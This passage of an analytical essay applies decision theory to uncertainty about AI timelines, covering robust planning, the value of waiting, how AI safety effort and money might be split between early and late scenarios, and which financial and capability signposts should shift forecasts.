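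Commitment is also right when half-measures achieve nothing. Suppose that developers build data centres only where a government can promise all 20 gigawatts by a fixed date. A half-built grid attracts none of them, so building in stages pays 10 in a boom instead of the 70 the ministry had counted on. Building in stages then doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability of a boom. To come out ahead at some probability, it would have to pay at least about 39 in a boom.

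Finally, the first country to commit may gain an advantage that latecomers can't. If early power supply makes the country the region's centre for AI, committing to a boom might score 200 points if the boom happens. With a 40% chance of a boom, committing would then have an expected value of 44 points, far more than building in stages, and it would also have the smallest maximum regret. A ministry that builds for a boom may also help bring it about, since Anderson and Zachary point out that some decisions are self-reinforcing, in that acting on a future makes it more likely.

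First-mover arguments are easy to abuse, though, because every competitor can make the same one. If four countries race and only one wins, a country with no special advantage has a one in four chance of earning the 200 points. If the losers earn 60 each, the average payoff in a boom is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 60 = 95, which is less than the 100 in the original table, so the ministry needs a reason to think it will win.

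Staying with a programme can matter more than choosing the right scenario. Sarma and colleagues argue that support for AI research, training and computing should continue whatever people currently believe about timelines. Research programmes take years to mature, and a government that stops and restarts them with each new forecast sets them back and may fall behind steadier competitors. This is a good argument for a steady budget, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

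### The complaint that robust plans are mediocre

Building in stages is never the best plan in hindsight, since it leaves the country 30 points short of the best plan in a boom and 35 points short in a bust. Critics will be able to name a plan that would have done better, but that plan differs between the two cases, and choosing the right one in advance would have required knowing the future. At a probability of 47%, the two commitments are worth the same, about 16 points each, while building in stages is worth about 30.

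The complaint is fair for some compromises, such as building for the average of 9.2 gigawatts. The ministry can test a compromise by comparing it with a coin toss between the two commitments, which would yield an average of 50 in a boom and −15 in a bust. Building in stages does better than the coin toss in both scenarios. The ministry should reject a compromise that would yield 40 in a boom and −20 in a bust, because it does worse than the coin toss in both.

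The complaint is also stronger for someone who makes many separate bets. An investor with shares in thirty start-ups may want each of them to commit fully to its own idea, since one great success can pay for the rest. A country has only one power grid. (How to divide a budget between the scenarios is a question of its own.)

Conversely, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) warn in *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* that planning only for the worst can lead military planners to overestimate the resources they need.

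### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve many more than two futures, and nobody hands the planners a table of payoffs. RAND calls its method of testing plans against many computer-generated scenarios "robust decision making". Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts normally predict the future and then look for the best plan. In robust decision making, they begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. There are four steps, which the planners repeat:

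1. *Propose.* The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, list what they are uncertain about and name one or more plans, often starting with the current one.
2. *Run.* Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. *Find the failures.* They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't. These conditions become the scenarios.
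4. *Weigh and revise.* The planners think of ways to fix the weakness, compare the difficulty of each fix with the failures it would prevent, and test the revised plan in the same way.

Lempert and colleagues describe the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

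The failures occurred when three things together drove up costs: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected. Any one of these alone did little damage.

The analysts then changed the plan so that the agency would compare its expected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. The early investments stayed the same, but the number of failures dropped to about 30. Adding more recycling and more water storage for dry years reduced it to 25. Other additions would have removed almost all the failures, but they were harder to carry out, and the agency accepted the 25.

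The analysts chose the 200 futures to cover a wide range, not to match their likelihood, so failing in 120 of them doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure. The improvement from 120 failures to 30 also depends on the model's assumption that the agency will act promptly every time the gap grows, for decades.

The method can also show that a disputed forecast hardly matters, or that a neglected one matters a lot. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the result depended mostly on how likely a very large attack was and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing, but at almost any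 other level of payment, the guarantee saved money.

The energy ministry might find from such an analysis that building in stages fails only if demand rises sharply before 2030 and turbines take more than five years to arrive. A table with one column for boom and one for bust would not show this weakness. The minister could address it by paying for faster delivery or ordering some equipment early.

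### An application to AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies the principles of this method to AI. Mengesha and colleagues object to governments ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is.

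They collected scenarios in four classes: a small group using AI to seize power, humans losing control of an AI system, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the crises that came to mind, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. That makes 32 combinations across the four classes, but the paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

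Next they listed 65 government capabilities, each an action combined with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. They had time to rate only 13 of them. For each capability in each scenario, they asked:

- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would using it do?

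They then ranked the capabilities by five rules that a government might adopt. One counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. The paper calls this rule "no-regret", but unlike regret in the ministry's table, it involves no comparison with the best plan. The other four count only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, only those that harm nobody else, only those with no substitute, or only those with no substitute in the worst scenarios.

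Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, governments could start on both before they agree on how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, which mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of the scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems in use. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance, and the gap was widest for loss of control.

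The results also support the argument that half-measures may achieve nothing. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so a government with 11 of them might be no better off than one with none. In the biological scenarios, few were essential, and a government could improve its defences step by step.

Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat their rankings as tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves, giving each capability at most two ratings, and nobody knows whether a larger panel of experts would agree. Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, including more scenarios of one kind also gives that kind more weight. The researchers mention a US list of 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

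The main limitation for someone planning for both a boom and a bust is that every scenario in the collection is a disaster caused by capable AI, and none involves stalled progress or a financial crash. A capability that helps in most of these scenarios might still be a waste of money in a bust. The two cheapest recommendations would waste little money if the crisis never came. They are to decide in advance which institution leads the response to each type of crisis, and to check that officials have working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators.

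### The value of waiting

The energy ministry can't return a power station, and it probably can't buy back land once someone has built houses on it. If it could reverse either decision without loss, it could commit to whichever scenario looked more likely with little harm. An irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because the ministry can't use anything it learns later to change it.

We can use the payoff table to calculate the value of waiting. Suppose the ministry can postpone its choice for two years without losing any points, and will then know which scenario it is in. It will commit to a boom if there is one, scoring 100 points, and to a bust otherwise, scoring 30. With a 40% chance of a boom, the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58 points. The best plan without waiting has an expected value of 25, so waiting gains the ministry 33 points on average.

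It won't know for certain, of course. Suppose that after two years the evidence points to the right scenario 80% of the time, and the ministry follows it:

- There is a boom and the evidence says so: 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, for 100 points.
- There is a boom and the evidence points to a bust: 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, for 0 points.
- There is a bust and the evidence says so: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, for 30 points.
- There is a bust and the evidence points to a boom: 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, for −60 points.

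The expected payoff is 32 + 0 + 14.4 − 7.2 = 39.2, so waiting still gains the ministry about 14 points. The gain shrinks as the evidence gets worse, and if no useful evidence will emerge in two years, the ministry has no reason to wait.

Building in stages lets the ministry wait without losing the chance to act. It pays for land and permits it may never need, but it can still build most of what a boom would require.

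### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are a well-known example of a plan based on this idea. They protect 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property from tidal floods, according to the BBC's *Thames flood defences must be raised sooner, says Environment Agency*. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, should keep working until 2070, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The authorities may waste a huge sum if they build for the worst projection now, but London may flood if they build for the mildest.

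In 2012, the Environment Agency and its partners published a plan that postpones the choice for as long as is safe. It sets out several "adaptive pathways", or sequences of actions, and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change. The agency's engineers maintain the existing walls and monitor the estuary. They also set aside the land that future defences would need, as the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* describes. The energy ministry would do the same with its land and permits.

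There are seven options for the end of the century. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists among them an upgrade of the present barrier, four areas of marsh that could store flood water, and a new barrier further downstream. All seven remain open. (Which observations should trigger a change of plan is a separate question, for AI as for rivers.)

The first full review of the plan also shows the limits of waiting. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for choosing among the seven options has been brought forward from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. One reason, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*, is that the upgrades will take significantly longer than planners had thought.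 The planners had overestimated how long they could safely wait, and they discovered this in time because they had scheduled reviews.

### When waiting becomes a commitment

The Thames plan works because the sea rises slowly. Its planners have about thirty years between choosing an option and needing it, so reviewing the plan every ten years is enough to catch a mistake. An AI boom could allow much less time. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s.

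The figure of 58 points for waiting is right only if starting late does no harm. If demand grows so fast that the data centres go elsewhere before power stations ordered in two years' time are ready, waiting earns the ministry 0 points in a boom. The value of waiting then falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, the same as committing to a bust today, even if the minister meant to keep her options open.

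In between, whether to wait depends on how much a late start would still be worth. Even with perfect information after two years, waiting beats building in stages only if a late start in a boom still earns at least 17.5 of the original 100 points. The ministry can't calculate the value of a late start precisely, but it can ask manufacturers how long turbines take to deliver and check how many years the last few permits took, which is much easier than working out when transformative AI will arrive.

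Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work. A government that waits until AI causes layoffs to begin this work will leave people unprotected when they most need help. It can pass the law and build the system now, then decide how much to spend once the effects are visible.

Waiting for experts to agree is an especially poor reason to delay. They may keep disagreeing until events settle the question, and by then it will be too late to prepare.

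Sarma and colleagues also describe how this argument can go too far. Anyone can defend one more precaution by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent, while the harm done by acting too early is hard to see because nobody can count the research that never happened because of a badly designed rule. They therefore recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as having officials who can evaluate AI systems. They concede that even much of this work won't be ready in time under the shortest timelines, so governments should begin at once with whatever they can finish quickly.

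## Dividing effort and money between scenarios

The people who work on AI risk don't all have to prepare for the same future. Some can assume that transformative AI will arrive within five years, while others start projects that need fifteen. One person can rarely do both well. Suppose one researcher, working full-time, could produce 10 units of useful work for an early arrival or 2 for a late one, and a colleague could produce 3 or 9. If each divides their time equally between the two scenarios, they produce a total of 6.5 units for an early arrival and 5.5 for a late one. If the first works only on early arrival and the second only on late arrival, they produce 10 and 9.

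Ord told Wiblin that the AI safety community should have someone working on every plausible timeframe, but that individuals needn't each cover them all. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had also preferred separate efforts for early and late AI to a single strategy for both. There is much more disagreement about how many people should work on each timeframe.

### Ord's case for slow projects

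Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do more. Hedging would mean doing somewhat more work on an early arrival than its probability alone justifies. In *Broad Timelines*, he suspects they may have gone further and bet on an early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

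Ord's main example is a book, which needs about five years to have real influence, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AI might come too soon, and he is now glad he wrote it. He makes the same case for founding organisations, training students and building new research fields. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

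The 80% is probably too high, because a book doesn't deliver all its value in year five. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about twelve years after he wrote the essay. If the chance that the book is still in time falls steadily from 80% in year five to 50% in year twelve, and its influence is spread evenly over those years, it keeps about 65% of its value. Ord's argument can survive this correction. He told Wiblin that losing even 50% of a five-year project's value wouldn't matter if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. But few projects are that much better, and they're hard to recognise in advance, whereas Ord picked *The Precipice* as his example after it had succeeded.

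Fear of embarrassment can distort the choice in either direction. Ord thinks people avoid slow projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that people would avoid working on scenarios where AI arrives early, because twenty years of such work would very likely look wasted in hindsight.

### Greenblatt's reply

The leading comment under Ord's essay on LessWrong is by Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He accepts that the distribution should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives three reasons:

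- *Effort does more good if AI comes soon.* Fewer people are working on that case. Less will have changed by then, so it's easier to choose the right approach. He also thinks an early arrival is more dangerous and that most work achieves more in dangerous situations, though he notes that this depends on his views about the risk. Finally, planning for the near future keeps people's thinking concrete, which he expects to reduce bias.
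- *An early arrival is likely enough.* He gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts would widen his distribution a bit and make the median later, but he doesn't think this changes the conclusion.
- *The work carries over.* If AI comes late, work aimed at an early arrival will usually still be useful and do little harm. He thinks that work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

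The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the work should go beyond preventing a disaster and aim to make the future better, and that such work might achieve more on longer timelines. He doesn't currently agree but is very uncertain.

Ord accepts much of the first reason. He agreed in the interview with Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. Working out what split their assumptions imply helps show where the two still differ.

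### The best split

If the value of effort is logarithmic, each doubling of the effort on a scenario adds the same amount of value. Cotton-Barratt considers this a reasonable assumption when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The next doubling is then about as likely to solve the problem as the last one was.

Let p be the probability of an early arrival and x the share of effort that goes to it. Let L be the leverage, meaning how many times as much good the same amount of effort does if AI comes early as it does if AI comes late. The expected value is

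pL ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

1. Moving a little more effort to the early scenario gains pL/x per unit of effort moved.
2. It loses (1 − p)/(1 − x) per unit in the late scenario.
3. If the gain is larger than the loss, the community should move more effort, and if it is smaller, it should move some back. At the best split they are equal.
4. Solving for x gives x = pL/(pL + 1 − p).

Each scenario's share is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage. If the early scenario has a 20% chance and a leverage of 5, and the late one has a leverage of 1, their weights are 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early scenario's share is then 1/1.8, or 56%.

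| Leverage of an early arrival | Early share at a 10% chance | Early share at a 20% chance | Early share at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 36% | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 53% | 71% | 91% |

If "most people" means more than half, Greenblatt's advice requires leverage above 4 at Ord's probability of 20%, but only above 1 at Greenblatt's own 50%. Much of the dispute about work could therefore come from their different probabilities. But Greenblatt's 50% is for the automation of AI research, which might happen before AI transforms the world, so the two estimates may be closer than they appear.

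The formula gives the best share for the whole community, so someone deciding what to work on also needs to know what everyone else is doing. If the best early share is 56% and 80% of people already work on an early arrival, the next person should work on a late one, even if she agrees with all of Greenblatt's estimates. Nobody seems to have counted how many people work on each. One reader of Ord's essay thought the community was doing too little about an early arrival, because research on problems other than alignment hardly ever explains how anyone would solve them in time if AI came soon.

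### People who will join later

Work on the early scenario is more neglected partly because more people will have time to join if AI comes late. Suppose 100 people work on AI risk today, 200 more will join in time if AI comes late, and a given amount of effort does equal good in both scenarios. If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, 60 of the 100 should work on the early scenario. The other 40 and the 200 newcomers make 240 people for the late scenario, four times as many, which matches the odds of 80 to 20. If 400 people were going to join, all of today's 100 should work on the early scenario. Anyone who calculates this way should leave neglect out of L to avoid counting it twice.

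The calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how many people join. Cotton-Barratt compared two models that make opposite assumptions about this, using median guesses from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guess was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come within twenty years as in the following fifty.

In the first model, work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. The researchers guessed that a late arrival would receive 10 times as much work in total as an early one, and that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early one. Extra work on an early arrival is then 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on a late one. In the second model, work attracts more work, so anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far also adds 1% to all the work done later. People had so far done about 3 times as much work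 on the late problem as on the early one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on a late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The guesses behind them varied widely, with those for the amount of work a late arrival would receive ranging from 1.4 to 30. Still, the models suggest that people working on an early arrival should try to solve the problem itself, while those working on a late one should put more effort into bringing in others.

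### How large is the leverage?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether effort does much more good if AI comes soon. It compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and its conclusions depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | When it has the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Research and policy work to prevent an AI takeover, by experienced people who can start now | Closer to 2027 |
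| Money spent on preventing a takeover | Closer to 2035 |
| Improving the future if no takeover happens | 2045 |

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the future goes badly for another reason. Two researchers at Forethought estimated how much better a future without a takeover would be if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. One said 29% better and the other 54%. They worry more about a handful of people seizing power if the timeline is very short, and about authoritarian governments having more influence if it is very long. By these estimates, someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if she could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points.

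The two researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed which timeline came out best. Their figures can't settle the dispute, but they show that anyone who claims a leverage of 5 needs to argue for it. The researchers also tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover focus on long timelines, which supports the objection Greenblatt takes most seriously.

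### Work that is useful in both scenarios

Greenblatt's third reason can matter more than the leverage. Suppose a fraction t of the work on an early arrival is also useful if AI comes late, but work on a late arrival is useless if AI comes early. With logarithmic returns, the best early share is the share from the formula divided by 1 − t, up to a maximum of 100%. If half the work carries over, a share of 20% becomes 40%. A share of 56% reaches the 100% maximum, so nobody should work only on a late arrival.

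This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing carries over the other way. An organisation founded for the long term may be quite useful in its third year. Work on short timelines can also do harm if AI comes late. A reader replying to Greenblatt gave the example of people who join the race to build AI because they expect it soon and want a safety-minded company in front. If they are wrong about the date, they may have made AI arrive earlier and left less time to prepare.

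### Backing views that can't be compared

The formula works only if people can measure the value of both kinds of work in the same units. Suppose a funder's advisers accept the 20% chance, but some claim that preparing for an early arrival is 1,000 times as valuable as anything else because humanity's survival depends on it. The formula then gives that work 200/200.8, or 99.6%, of the budget, so advisers can win nearly all the money for their preferred work by making the most extreme claim about what is at stake.

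Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed in his 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification* that a funder put substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looks best. A worldview in his sense combines beliefs about facts with values, such as how much animals or future generations matter. One reason he gave was that returns within each area diminish, so a large funder that backed only one area would soon run out of its best opportunities. Another was that a funder that stays active in several areas can learn about them and change course later.

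A funder could use this to divide money between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who consider AI a normal technology, without first agreeing on how much more one outcome matters. But the shares would be partly arbitrary, because a funder could raise a worldview's share by splitting it into two and giving each an equal budget, just as planners can give a bust too much weight by writing three scenarios about it. The approach is most useful for disagreements about values, because no future event will settle them. The formula is better when two camps disagree only about dates.

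### Mission hedging

Donors can also use mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most in the scenario where money is most needed. For example, a climate charity might hold oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil than expected.

In an invented example, AI has a 20% chance of a boom and an 80% chance of a bust. One dollar in AI shares becomes $3 in a boom and $0.50 in a bust, while one dollar in bonds stays at $1, so both are worth $1 on average. If a dollar does five times as much good in a boom as in a bust, each dollar in AI shares does 0.2 × 3 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4 units of good on average, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 = 1.8 for bonds. If a dollar does only half as much good in a boom, the shares do 0.7 units and the bonds 0.9. AI shares are a good mission hedge here only if money is more useful in a boom than in a bust.

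Forethought expects that on very short timelines the AI safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but couldn't spend most of the money well, because it takes time to train researchers and start organisations. AI shares would then pay most when money was hardest to use. If progress were slower, donors might have years to pay for AI systems that do research as well as people and are still under human control. Money could achieve a great deal in that case, so the argument for holding AI shares is stronger if the boom is slow than if it is sudden.

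The hedge also fails if AI becomes transformative but its investors lose money, as Britain's railway investors did in the 1840s, or if new companies overtake those whose shares the donors hold. The danger would be as great as in any other AI boom, but the donors would have lost their money.

Owning AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how employees of AI companies became rich and now fund organisations that evaluate those companies. A donor who would lose a lot of money if governments slowed AI down may also find the arguments for a slowdown less convincing.

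Finally, a donor has to consider what other donors hold. Suppose the same amount of money does k times as much good in a boom as in a bust. If returns to money are logarithmic and the shares are fairly priced, as in the example, the community should then have k times as much money in a boom as in a bust. If everyone held only AI shares, it would have six times as much, which is right only if k is 6. If k is 2, the community should hold a third of its money in AI shares and the rest in bonds. If other donors already hold far more than that in AI shares, a new donor should buy bonds.

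### If AI shares crash

AI safety funding probably already depends too much on AI shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest AI safety funder, had given to all causes in its history. The pledges aren't legally binding, and not all of the money would go to AI safety. If the valuation fell by 80%, the pledges would still be worth about $7.6 billion.

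A crash would therefore do the most damage to organisations that had already hired people because they expected more funding. This happened in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, offered large grants for work on AI safety and other risks. Some people left their jobs to start projects, and the money disappeared when the exchange collapsed that November. Many AI safety organisations get about 80% of their budget from a single funder. If one of them spends $10 million a year and that funder halves its grants, the organisation loses $4 million.

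How harmful this is depends on the cause of the crash. If AI shares fall because the technology has stalled, there is less money but more time, and the hedge has worked roughly as intended. But shares can also fall while AI keeps improving. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost more than half its market value in 2018 and again in 2022, and AI research continued both times. A crash might also make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists, which would make it harder to raise money elsewhere.

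The slow projects that Ord recommends are especially exposed to a fall in AI shares. They need steady funding for five or ten years, and they are useful if AI comes late, which is when AI shares are likely to do badly. A crash could therefore end these projects in the scenario they were meant for. Donors can avoid this by funding them from bonds or other assets that don't depend on AI, and by setting aside several years' budget at the start.

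### When the parts are too small

Splitting effort between scenarios may leave every part too small to matter. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first small amount of effort extremely valuable, so some effort always goes to both scenarios. In many projects, the first small amount achieves little. For example, a country that needs a new vaccine for everyone gains almost nothing by doubling its vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million.

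Suppose that a team needs at least 30 people to achieve anything in either scenario, and that a community has 40. If the community splits them equally, neither team of 20 can achieve anything. It should instead put everyone on the scenario with the higher product of probability and leverage. If the early scenario has a 20% chance and a leverage of 5, and the late one has an 80% chance and a leverage of 1, that is the early scenario (1 compared with 0.8). A community of 400 has more than enough people for both teams, so the objection to splitting is much weaker.

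The AI safety field is probably large enough to divide its effort and money between scenarios. Coefficient Giving alone increased its grants for technical AI safety from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. This is mild evidence against strongly diminishing returns at that scale, and it means the funder had not run out of good projects. However, its technical safety team had only three people to assess them, and their time would be much harder to divide than the money.

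Some individual projects are still too small to divide, such as preparing for an AI crisis in which a government needs nearly every capability at once. A small donor with, say, $50,000 has a simpler choice because her money will hardly change the returns in either scenario. She can give all of it to the scenario that larger funders have most neglected relative to its probability and leverage.

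## Which observations should shift belief between scenarios

A minister who considers both a boom and a bust gains little from having two scenarios if she never changes the probabilities she assigns them. For each observation she plans to track, she should decide in advance how much it would change those probabilities, based on how likely it is in a boom compared with a bust.

Suppose a planner starts at even odds between a boom and a bust, and chooses a signpost with a 60% chance of appearing by the end of next year in a boom and a 30% chance in a bust. If it appears, the odds of a boom become 0.6 to 0.3, or 2 to 1. If it doesn't, they become 0.4 to 0.7, or 4 to 7. She can multiply the ratios for several signposts only if the signposts are independent within each scenario.

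| What happens by the end of the year | Odds of boom to bust | Probability of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| The signpost appears | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The signpost doesn't appear | 4 to 7 | 36% |
| Three independent signposts appear | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three signposts that share one cause appear | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Something happens that is equally likely in both scenarios | 1 to 1 | 50% |

To see the effect of a shared cause, suppose the signposts are record funding rounds at three AI companies. Each round has a 90% chance of happening if investors are optimistic and a 10% chance if they aren't, and the chance that investors are optimistic is 62.5% in a boom and 25% in a bust. Any one round is still twice as likely in a boom as in a bust. But once the first has happened, the minister already knows that investors are probably optimistic, so she learns little more from the other two.

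Another rise in spending on data centres should not shift belief if it is equally likely in both scenarios. Spending on Britain's railways kept rising after railway shares had started to fall. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI, but it shows that the industry believes in near-term progress, and they note that bubbles occur. A cut in spending could be much more informative than a rise. If spending has a 98% chance of rising next year in a boom and a 90% chance in a bust, a rise moves the minister's belief in a boom from 50% to 52%, while a failure to rise moves it to 17%.

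She should also check which changes would affect her decision. With the payoffs used earlier, the energy ministry should build in stages as long as the chance of a boom is between 33% and 65%. That chance starts at 40%. One 2-to-1 signpost raises it to 57%, so the plan stays the same. A second independent one raises it to 73%, and the ministry should then commit to a boom. If the first signpost fails to appear, the chance falls to 28%, and the ministry should commit to a bust.

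### What to look for

A single observation usually bears on only one of these questions.

| Question | More likely in a boom | More likely in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: how good is AI? | Gains spread from coding and mathematics to work that needs judgment. | Gains stay confined to tasks that a computer can check. |
| Payback: do investors get their money back? | AI companies' revenue outgrows the bills for their data centres. | Revenue stalls, and companies try to get out of their contracts. |
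| Diffusion: do people and firms change how they work? | Productivity rises in ordinary firms that use AI. | Growth comes mainly from building data centres. |

### Capability

METR published new results on AI's abilities in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. But the progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

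Developers can train AI by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Such training is harder for tasks where success is vague or takes years to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. If METR's staff adopted a test that an AI designed, that would therefore be a useful sign of progress on such tasks.

Forecasters should also be careful with METR's chart of task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolates from the years when AI passed through the easier range may overestimate future progress.

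The strongest evidence for a boom in capability is METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's progress has become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even a 1.5-fold speedup would be very unlikely in a technical plateau. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves much less weight.

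Outsiders can't easily check the acceleration, because it depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The main evidence on the other side, Naam's finding that AI completes only very short tasks in real work, uses data from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The two findings concern different companies as well as different measures. If Anthropic published its models' success rates on its own staff's tasks, that could settle much of the disagreement.

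### Payback

The best financial figures come from Anthropic, which had to file its accounts with the US regulator before it sold shares to the public in November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of its headline loss of $104 billion over nine months was an accounting charge that involved no cash.

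Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. About $70 billion is due within twelve months. The company has plenty of cash for now, with $132 billion at the end of September and another $107 billion from the share sale and a private placement. But it will need much more revenue later, and its growth has slowed. Judging by its filed figures, revenue rose about 140% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% from the second to the third.

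OpenAI's figures are less reliable because the company is still private and the figures come from press reports or from OpenAI itself. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* cites the Financial Times for a quarterly operating loss of around $13.5 billion. OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and now hopes for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It forecasts its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. That forecast is a good signpost because it has a number and a date, and a large shortfall would be more likely in a bust.

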